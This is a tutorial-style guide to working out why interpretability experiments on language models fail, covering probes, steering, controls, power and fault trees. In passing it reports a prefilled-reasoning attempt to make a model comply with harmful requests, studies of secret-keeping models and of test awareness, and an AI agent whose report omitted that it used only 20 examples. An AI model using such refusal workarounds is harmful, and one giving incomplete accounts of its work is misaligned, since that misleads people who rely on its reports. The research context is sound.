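# How to diagnose why an interpretability experiment failed

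## What an interpretability experiment is and why its failure is ambiguous

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computation the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this research with behavioural evaluation, which compares a model's outputs with reference answers and treats the model as a black box. An interpretability experiment tests a claim about what happens inside a model, for example that, at a certain point in its processing, a language model keeps track of whether a film review is favourable.

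Interpretability experiments often fail, and it is hard to tell why. The claim being tested may be false, or the researcher may have used the wrong examples, looked in the wrong part of the network or made a programming error. Diagnosing a failed experiment means working out which of these happened, and that requires some knowledge of what the experiments consist of.

### The parts of a language model

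The example used throughout is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which gave small language models film-review prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word like "great", or with a word like "terrible" if the adjective and the verb are negative.

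A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. GPT-2 small, one of the models in the study, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. Its activations form a grid, with token positions along one side, layers along the other and one activation in each cell.

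In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP part transforms information at a single token position, and the attention part (Attn) moves information between positions. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small combines sentiment from the adjective and the verb into a summary at the later token "movie", then uses all three positions to produce the answer.

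Single numbers in the residual stream seldom mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector in the space of activations that they take to stand for a concept or behaviour. The simplest recipe averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}$$

Projecting a new activation onto $v$ then gives a sentiment score. Tigges and colleagues computed the direction in five ways and got similar directions, with cosine similarities of 73% to 99% between them, compared with at most 2.4% for a random direction.

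### The methods

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. The standard observational method is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a probe can separate positive from negative reviews, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

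Interventions help test whether a model uses a particular component or direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, to change what the model does. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed fairly coherent. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what changes. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence film reviews, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and ablating it only at the commas removed 36%.

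In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and on "This movie was terrible", copies the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes. If it does, something at that layer and position affects the answer.

Two newer tools aim to spare the researcher from naming the concept in advance, or from building a separate classifier for each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. Joshi and colleagues write its training goal as

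$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a))\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(a)\rVert_1$$

where $\phi$ turns the activation $a$ into latents and $\psi$ turns them back. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. The hope is that some latent will turn out to respond to praise, say.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle receives three activations from a film review and a question about whether the sentiment is positive. The oracle is not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a concept can be present in the activations even when the oracle cannot put it into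 words.

### The chain of assumptions

Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on a new model, and the probe does no better than guessing. The researcher made at least seven assumptions in expecting it to succeed.

1. The behaviour exists. A model that cannot tell good reviews from bad gives the researcher nothing to explain. Tigges and colleagues dropped 17% of the Treebank examples for this reason, keeping only those that their model classified correctly.
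2. The model represents the property, in a form that the method can read. Linear probes and directions presuppose that concepts lie along straight lines in activation space. Barez and colleagues treat this as an unproven hypothesis that holds in some settings, and they cite features that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.
3. The data pick the property out. If all the favourable reviews in the sample were also long, a probe could learn length. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors in such data might equally be a neuron for men, and only examples that separate the two can settle it.
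4. The researcher examines the right place. The choice of layer, token position and component is called localization. The sentiment direction from the toy reviews carried over to real ones best near the middle of the network, and anyone who looked only at the adjectives would have missed what the model stores at the commas.
5. The method's objective, meaning the quantity that it is trained to optimise, suits the goal. Nothing in the formula for a sparse autoencoder mentions sentiment. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries can reach similar values of the objective, so good training figures do not guarantee a latent for the concept the researcher cares about.
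6. The code is correct and its settings are workable. One of the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a narrow dataset reached 91% on a task with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. A team that had tried only the latter would have reported a much weaker method.
7. The metric can show success. In another of their tests, a five-point scale gave more than two points only for noticing that something was wrong with a model's general behaviour. Most of the models in that test behaved normally outside one narrow topic, so the higher scores may have been out of reach for any method.

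Even when each assumption is likely to hold, at least one may well fail. If all seven were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 48%.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

Philosophers of science have known this difficulty for more than a century. Write $T$ for the claim under test (here, that the model represents sentiment), $A_1$ to $A_6$ for the other six assumptions, and $O$ for the result that they jointly predict. Then

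$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_6) \rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg O \rightarrow (\neg T \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_6)$$

When a prediction fails, the experiment shows that there is at least one error among the propositions used to make it, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us," as the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reproduces the passage.

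The encyclopedia's example from astronomy shows that this ambiguity has practical consequences. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They were right, and their search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Vulcan did not exist.

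The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge and strengthened it, claiming that one can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* stresses that Duhem made a weaker claim, limited to physics, that it is ambiguous what a failed prediction disconfirms. Diagnosis needs only Duhem's claim, but Quine's is still relevant because a researcher attached to a method can always find something else to blame.

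*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs particle, describes how physicists reduced this ambiguity by testing each auxiliary assumption separately and under several conditions, in some cases before the collider was built. These tests rely on assumptions too, so the ambiguity remains in a milder form, as a question of probabilities. Interpretability researchers can also test their assumptions this way. Unlike researchers in most sciences, they can easily build a version of their object of study in which the effect should be absent, such as the same network with random weights.

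### Four kinds of failure

Researchers use the word "failure" for at least four different outcomes, and each casts suspicion on different assumptions.

One is a null result, where the probe does no better than guessing or the intervention changes nothing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations for them must differ, but that if the readings are the same, the activations may still differ in a way the probe cannot register. A null result from ablation is also ambiguous, because the network may have a second pathway that does the same job, or the ablation may not have removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that after a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on what was left recovered the original accuracy. A null result from one intervention also doesn't show that the information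 is missing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a model in which a probe found the information but no intervention had a selective effect, and attributes this to entanglement with the model's general capacity.

The effect can also be weaker than that of a baseline, a simpler method given the same task. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals, but on one of the three tasks they did worse than a prompting method that has the model complete a phrase like "The secret is". In a case like this, the tool clearly extracts some information, but it is unclear whether anyone has a reason to prefer it.

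An apparent success can also fail a control, which repeats the experiment in conditions where the effect should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, describes such a control. BERT, an older language model, was given 300 sentences from film reviews after all its weights had been set at random. A simple probe still predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing, but different words still produced different activations, which a probe can use. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a method for inferring the meaning of a model's internal features scored well even on random ones.

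The last kind of failure is a result that does not transfer to out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or of a different kind than the training set. In the film-review study, the best direction flipped the model's verdict on 100% of the toy reviews but 53.5% of the real ones. For a direction found with a simpler clustering method, the rate fell from 72.7% to 14.8%. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing harmful requests that was found on chat data and did not transfer to ordinary web text.

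Whether a result counts as a failure depends on what the researcher claimed. Often a probe performs well, but steering along its direction does nothing. This is evidence against the claim that the model uses the direction, but not against the claim that the information is readable. Claiming use when the evidence shows only readability is an overstatement, and such overstatements are widespread. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

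### The procedure

Parts of the method come from three other fields that have long had to reason from a failure back to its cause. Clinical differential diagnosis provides a ranked list of possible explanations, which the physician revises as test results come in. Research on diagnostic error catalogues the ways this goes wrong, including premature closure, which is accepting one explanation before testing the alternatives. Fault-tree analysis, from safety engineering, uses a diagram to break a failure down into the combinations of events that could produce it.

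Applied to an interpretability experiment, the procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the failure is real, and establish which of the four kinds it is.
2. List the candidate causes, stating each one so that a test could count against it, and arrange them in a fault tree.
3. Rank the candidates and decide the order in which to test them.
4. Run the tests, which concern the data, the localization, the scale of the model, the objective of the method, and whether the person or program reading the tool's output could make use of it.
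5. Report which causes the tests excluded and which remain open.

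## Confirm that the failure is real

Some failures disappear when the researcher reruns the code or adds a control, so it makes sense to run a few checks before looking for causes. Most of these checks need little new computation.

### Write the failure as one sentence

"The probe didn't work" is too vague to check. A usable statement names the model, the data, the place in the network, the metric, the baseline and the size of the shortfall. For an imaginary sentiment experiment it might read:

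> A linear probe on the layer 6 residual stream of GPT-2 small, at the last token, reached an AUROC of 0.58 on 400 held-out reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.80.

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With 400 reviews, luck would rarely produce 0.58. The probe therefore detects some signal but scores below its baseline, which is a different failure from detecting nothing. A researcher who doesn't know the baseline score can't yet tell whether 0.58 is low. It also helps to record the model version, random seed and numerical precision, since changing the precision alone can alter a model's answers and therefore the labels.

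### Rerun the code

Faulty code is common in this field. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by human researchers.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one fault in reproducibility, mostly because of problems running the code, and 80% had at least one fault in coherence, meaning a mismatch between the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions. The average failure rate across individual checks was 60% for execution quality and 27.3% for consistency. The most common consistency fault, a missing measure of statistical uncertainty, affected all 20 of the agents' projects and four of the ten human ones.

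The 60% should be discounted somewhat, because MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of the three. Two of the four execution checks also concern redundant or irrelevant code, which isn't necessarily wrong. Human reviewers agreed with MechEvalAgent on redundancy only 30–40% of the time, compared with over 80% across all checks. But MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults that the humans found, plus 51 that they had missed. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project.

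One of the faults made a result look weaker than it was. An AI agent replicating work on how a language model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, the set of components it held responsible for the behaviour. MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The first agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. Bai and colleagues caught the discrepancy by having a fresh session repeat the experiment without access to the original report, so that it couldn't copy the expected numbers. A human team can do the same by asking a colleague to rerun the experiment from the written plan.

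Code can also run without error and return a plausible but wrong number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures of this kind. They come from a study of what makes four openly available models (OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS) refuse harmful requests, reported in a companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Each failure appeared on only one or two of the four models, and nobody has yet tested the protocols the paper bases on these failures outside this one research programme.

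One of the six was an attribution error. The aim was to find which parts of OLMo-3 write the refusal direction into the residual stream. Because the residual stream is the sum of all the parts' contributions, the ratio of their total to the measured value should be 1. The ratio was 3.05, but the automatic test passed because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90.

The cause was a detail of OLMo-3's design. Llama and Qwen add the output of each attention or MLP block to the residual stream as it is, but OLMo-3 rescales it first. For a block with output $x$, it adds

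$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}} \odot x$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned list of weights, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The usual decomposition leaves this step out. The factor in front of $x$ is the same for every part of the block, so multiplying each part's contribution by it gives the exact share. With this correction the ratio fell from 3.05 to 0.9999, and the share credited to the MLP blocks rose from 0.23 to 0.384. The protocol is to check how the architecture rescales its outputs, apply the factor where needed, and require a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The upper limit matters as much as the lower one.

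### Measure the noise between runs

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights of a probe or the order of its training examples. If changing the seed shifts the result by as much as the result fell short of what was expected, the apparent failure may be random variation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit is an estimate with variance, because it depends on which inputs the researcher sampled, and notes that papers seldom report this uncertainty. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), that study found that EAP-IG, an automated method for finding circuits, can return substantially different circuits from run to run on the same dataset. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds also learned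 substantially different features. So if one autoencoder has no latent for sentiment, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent sentiment, and it is worth checking a second autoencoder trained with another seed.

The amount of noise depends on what the researcher measures. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors out of circuits, drew its training examples twice from the same pools. The connections in the two resulting circuits overlapped by only 58% on one task and 77% on another, but the steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and nearly the same effects on behaviour. A researcher who compared only the connections might have reported a failed replication, even though the steering effects barely changed. Two draws are too few to estimate the spread well, but enough to reveal a difference of this size.

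### Calculate what the experiment could have detected

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the experiment would reliably detect, usually with 80% power. For an ordinary test at the 5% significance level it is roughly

$$\mathrm{MDE} \approx 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the measurement. If a researcher tests a probe on 100 balanced examples, its accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points when it is guessing, so the minimum detectable effect is 14 points. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would fail to beat chance significantly about half the time. Getting the minimum down to 5 points takes nearly 800 examples.

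You can detect smaller effects by adding examples or by sampling more responses to each question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example in which sampling more responses cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose software tools fail silently, is a good model for reporting null results. Its six control experiments all found differences of less than 3 percentage points. Because the minimum detectable effects ranged from 17 to 23 points, the paper warns readers not to take these results as evidence that the treatments made no difference.

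A power calculation is necessary even when the other checks pass. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological analysis that gave a null result even though its positive controls worked. The power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. The paper recommends using the variation in the actual measurements for this calculation, because an assumed effect size can make the estimated sample size wrong by a factor of ten.

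Low power can also create a false contrast between two results. Using 11 pairs of prompts, Reblitz-Richardson found that one intervention cleared its minimum detectable effect and another did not, and at first treated this as a difference in kind. A direct comparison of effect sizes on 23 pairs showed that both interventions had an effect. The patch restricted to moral content moved refusal by 0.028, and the full patch moved it by 0.083.

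### Look for ceilings and floors

More data doesn't help if the outcome being measured has no room to change. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, activation patching between matched requests raised Llama's tendency to refuse for some pairs and lowered it for others. The same procedure consistently lowered it in OLMo-3. The patching code seemed broken on Llama, and it was tempting to try a larger run next.

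A power calculation on the saved data showed that a larger run would not help. Llama already refused 83–100% of these requests, so its refusal score had little room to rise. To check this explanation, Reblitz-Richardson looked at the model's moral judgement of the request, which the same patch should also affect. The judgement shifted consistently, so the patch was working.

The usual remedy is to choose inputs near the middle of the range, in this case requests that the model refuses about half the time, but GPT-OSS had hardly any. Reblitz-Richardson tried to make it comply with harmful requests by starting its reasoning for it with an argument that the request was acceptable. It complied in none of seven cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43% (a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit at $3/n$). When the experiment used a graded series of arguments, the strongest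 ones worked in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when repeated.

A floor effect can hide a change just as a ceiling effect can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered models on whether they recognise that they are being tested, but the scores were already close to zero before steering, so a reduction would hardly have shown up.

Models sometimes get similar scores because the rating scale is too coarse to separate them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) suggests checking this by replacing vague ratings with counts of concrete things, such as reasoning steps or contradictions, and scoring the same data again. If the scores now spread out, the old scale was too coarse. If they are still similar, the models probably don't differ on that behaviour, and the researcher needs other test cases or other models.

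Probe scores have limits too, and the data set them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a score against two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict at best. For scores in $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, the useful quantity is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

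Garg tested this on small transformers that estimate an effect by pooling several noisy studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's score for an important intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that quantity, not because the probe failed to transfer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it.

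In that experiment, Garg could calculate both the ceiling and the floor exactly. For ordinary language data the ceiling is usually unknown, which makes a low score harder to interpret. The floor is easier to estimate, and it can show that an apparent success is not real. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98.

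### Run a positive control

A positive control is a case where the researcher knows the effect exists. If the method misses it there, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that the effect is absent. For a sentiment probe, one could add a weak artificial signal to the activations of the positive reviews and check whether the probe detects it.

In the main example, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether OLMo-3's refusal direction, at the token just before the model begins its answer, lies within a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from directions for moral content. Reblitz-Richardson measured the fraction of a direction's length that remains after projection onto the subspace, which is 1 for a direction inside it and 0 for one at right angles to it.

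As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson scored each moral direction against a subspace built from the others. These scores should have been high, but they were 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions, drawn to match how the activations vary, gave a null distribution (the range of scores expected when there is nothing to find) with a 95th percentile of 0.557. Since even the moral directions did not score above that threshold, a low score for refusal could not have shown that refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

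The explanation is that activations at this token vary in very few ways. The participation ratio estimates how many:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure the variance along each principal axis. If the variance is spread evenly over $k$ axes, the ratio is $k$, and if one axis carries nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. At this token the ratio was 14.7, although each activation contains thousands of numbers. A random direction in a $d$-dimensional space typically has about $\sqrt{3/d}$ of its length inside a given three-dimensional subspace. That is less than 0.03 for 4,000 dimensions but 0.45 for 14.7, so random directions here overlap substantially with almost any three-dimensional subspace.

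The researcher first compares the participation ratio with its value after shuffling each dimension separately across the examples, which keeps the variation in each dimension but destroys the correlations between them. At the corresponding token in all four models, the ratio was 4–8% of the shuffled value. A ratio this low is a warning sign, and the researcher then uses the positive control to decide whether the measure works. GPT-OSS also had a low ratio, but its control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the measure still worked there. If the control fails, the researcher can measure at another token or use another measure. Reblitz-Richardson instead compared the refusal direction with the direction for moral judgement at the same token, a comparison that does not involve the moral subspace.

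Many experiments have no positive control, and their reports should say so. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, rules out two specific faults in the measurements behind its null result. It also states that, without a positive control, the smallest effect it could have detected is unknown.

### Compare the result with a null distribution

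A null distribution can come from random directions, shuffled labels, or a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used the last two to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Its influential random-weights test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens. Maps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not. A second test compared maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

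An edge detector, which involves no training, produces pictures strikingly similar to saliency maps. People had trusted these maps partly because they looked right, outlining the bird in a picture of a bird.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on specially built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method can therefore fail the test because the task was unsuitable.

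*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for extending this kind of test to the whole field. Its example of the untrained BERT shows why beating random guessing is too low a bar. The researcher should run the entire analysis on $B$ randomised versions of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

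Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ is the score on randomised version $b$. Twenty versions are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

Comparing probes with those on randomised copies of the model, instead of with guessing, can make a large difference. Sentiment probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the randomised copies. In the small language model Pythia-160m, the initial word representations already predicted the locations of named places fairly well ($R^2$ of about 0.45), and putting random layers on top reduced this to about 0.38. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what those initial representations contained.

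A layer that fails this test may still carry the information, because the test measures only what training added. Randomising a single block instead tests that block's contribution, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have reached its score by chance. If randomised networks gave an AUROC of 0.57, the imaginary probe's 0.58 would be no sign of anything learned. If they gave 0.50, it would be a weak trace, and the next steps would be different.

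*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the fixes for these faults so far have been statistical controls, introduced one method at a time. This is its reply to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses without testing them.

A null distribution can be faulty. In Qwen2.5, one dimension accounts for 59% of the variation in the residual stream, so random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all point the same way. When Reblitz-Richardson projected these directions onto the moral subspace, the 95th percentile of the projections was 0.92 out of a possible 1. Almost no result could have exceeded that threshold, even if the effect was real.

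The protocol is to check the null's value and the share of variation in the largest dimension, then rescale every dimension to the same spread and recompute. Rescaling raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. A second check is to remove each dimension that carries more than 5% of the variation instead of rescaling. Rescaling can erase real structure, and the two methods sometimes disagree. In one case, refusal scored above its controls after rescaling but below them after removal. When the methods disagree, the advice is to change the prompt format or the token position, because no correction to the null will resolve the disagreement.

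A comparison with random directions also overturned one of the programme's own positive results. Steering Llama along a direction for harmfulness appeared to flip 23% of its replies. In a later test against random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction flipped none, while the 95th percentile of the flip rate for random directions was 61% at one strength and 83% at another. The replies were so close to the borderline that almost any disturbance could flip them.

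Beating the null is still only a minimum requirement. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test for matching sparse autoencoder latents to concepts correctly rejected all 16 fake latents. But only 45% of the real latents that passed had a specific effect on the matching concept when ablated, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control latents. Some of the other 55% may have had effects that the ablation missed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also reports a direction that beat its shuffled-label null but changed nothing when ablated.

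A failure that survives the checks below is ready for a list of possible causes.

| Check | Bad result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement | No baseline, or no exact place in the network | Fill in the gap |
| Code | A rerun gives another number, or the parts don't add up to the total | Fix the code and repeat the experiment |
| Seeds | Runs differ by as much as the shortfall | Add runs, or measure something more stable |
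| Power | The minimum detectable effect exceeds any plausible effect | Collect more data, or report the result as inconclusive |
| Ceiling or floor | The outcome is near its limit before the intervention | Use inputs near the middle of the range, or a graded intervention |
| Positive control | A known effect scores no higher than the null | Change the position or the measure, and make no claim of absence |
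| Null distribution | The null is close to the maximum score | Rescale the activations, or change the position |
| Randomised network | It scores as well as the trained one | Don't credit the score to what the model learned |

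## List the possible causes and arrange them in a fault tree

An experiment may fail for a reason the researcher didn't consider when designing it, so it makes sense to list every plausible cause before testing any.

### How clinicians build a differential

Clinicians making a differential diagnosis describe the problem before they consider diseases. *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* recommends forming a short "problem representation" as early as possible, which describes the illness with pairs of opposites: acute or chronic, single or multiple, continuous or recurrent. The one-sentence statement of an interpretability failure serves the same purpose. Useful opposites for it include all inputs or only some, and every layer or only one.

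The first candidate causes usually come from memory. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* describes a quick and mostly unreflective step called "script activation", in which the patient's signs remind the clinician of earlier cases. A script is a remembered outline of a disease, covering the conditions that make it likely, its mechanism, and the signs it produces. New information about the patient can activate more scripts.

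Students have fewer past cases to draw on, so teachers have them do this on paper. *Fostering clinical reasoning ability in preclinical students through an illness script worksheet* describes an exercise in which students read a case, summarise the problem and name the three most likely diagnoses in order. They fill in an illness script for each diagnosis and compare it with the summary. Finally, they choose tests and explain how each would help rule a diagnosis in or out.

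Categories help when a student has only one symptom to go on. One student in *Clerkship Students' Use of Clinical Reasoning Concepts After a Pre-clinical Reasoning Course* described thinking in "big buckets", such as inflammation, cancer and infection, and asking what could fall into each.

Most interpretability researchers are in the students' position. Few have traced enough failures to their causes to have reliable scripts, and the methods change every year or two. They will probably do better starting with the buckets.

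### A working list for interpretability

The list below has eight named causes and a ninth entry for everything else. Each entry gives the typical signs of the cause and a result that would count against it. The signs are rules of thumb based on how the methods work, not frequencies. The running example is the imaginary sentiment probe, which scored 0.58 while a classifier that only counts words scored 0.80.

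1. The data. Some labels may be wrong, or the probe may have learned a shortcut such as length. A common sign is a score that depends heavily on where the examples came from. If the labels are at fault, many of the probe's most confident mistakes will look correct to a person who reads them. It counts against this cause if the score stays low on a set that someone has labelled by hand and balanced for the obvious shortcuts.

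2. Localization. The information may be at another layer or token, or the intervention may act at a point where it has no lasting effect. Results that differ sharply between neighbouring layers or tokens point this way. A score that is equally low at every layer and position counts against it. A high score somewhere else needs confirming on new examples, because 12 layers and 30 positions give 360 chances for one probe to do well by luck.

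3. Scale, or absence of the representation. The model may be too small to represent the property, or its training may never have required it. In that case the model will also do badly at tasks that depend on the property, while larger models of the same family may do well at both. Good behaviour counts against this cause. If a model reliably distinguishes praise from complaint in reviews with much the same words, some of its activations must differ between the two.

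4. The objective. The method's training may have rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. A typical sign is that a sparse autoencoder has no latent for sentiment, although a dense probe, which reads the whole activation, finds sentiment in the same activations. If a method trained directly on sentiment labels fails as well, the objective is probably not to blame. The imaginary probe did train on such labels, so for that experiment this cause starts low on the list.

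5. The implementation. Passing the earlier checks makes a programming error less likely but doesn't exclude one. It is suspicious when a result changes with something irrelevant, such as how many reviews the program processes at once, or when it fails to change with something relevant, such as the strength of steering. An independent reimplementation that gives the same number is good evidence against an error, unless both versions rely on the same faulty library.

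6. The metric or the baseline. Two reasonable metrics may disagree, or the scores may contradict what anyone can see in the examples. A baseline can also have an unfair advantage. The word-counting classifier reads the whole review, while the probe sees the activation of one token. This cause loses ground if the gap remains under a second metric and against a baseline that had the same information and the same amount of tuning.

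7. The reader of the output. A person or another program has to interpret what many tools produce, and can get it wrong. One sign is that several readers draw different conclusions from the same output. If someone who already knows the right answer still can't find any support for it in the output, the fault lies earlier. A probe that returns a single score leaves little to interpret, so this entry hardly applies to the example.

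8. An unsound method. The method may not measure what its users believe it measures, whatever the model or data. Such a method fails even where researchers know the answer, or gives the same output for trained and untrained networks. Success on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, counts against this cause, provided that it resembles the model under study. A single failed experiment can hardly establish that a method is unsound, since the claim covers every other use of the method too.

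9. Other. This entry has no typical signs, and no single test can exclude it. It becomes less likely when repairing a named cause brings the result all the way up to what the researcher expected. A repair that closes only half the gap leaves room for another cause.

Different causes can produce the same signs. A probe may score poorly at every layer because the model doesn't represent the feature, because the labels are scrambled, or because the code that extracts activations has a bug. Signs can therefore suggest causes to list, but ruling one out requires a test.

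A test can rule out a cause only if the researcher has stated the cause precisely enough. Almost any result is compatible with "the data are bad". A more testable claim is "at least 10% of the training labels are wrong". If that is true, 100 randomly chosen examples should contain about ten or more errors, so a researcher who finds only one can cross the claim off.

An earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), sorts the faults of image classifiers by where they arise. Data contamination means defects in the training examples, such as wrong labels. Model contamination means defects in the network's weights, such as weights reset by a bug. Test-time contamination means that the inputs differ from those the network trained on, or that the program prepares them differently than it did in training.

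They then created such faults on purpose and checked whether explanation methods revealed them. In one case they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier reached 97% accuracy on pictures of the backgrounds alone, and the explanation methods correctly highlighted the background. In another case they flipped 10% of the training labels. For the mislabelled examples, the explanation methods produced pictures much like those from a correctly trained network, so the methods were of little use for finding the errors.

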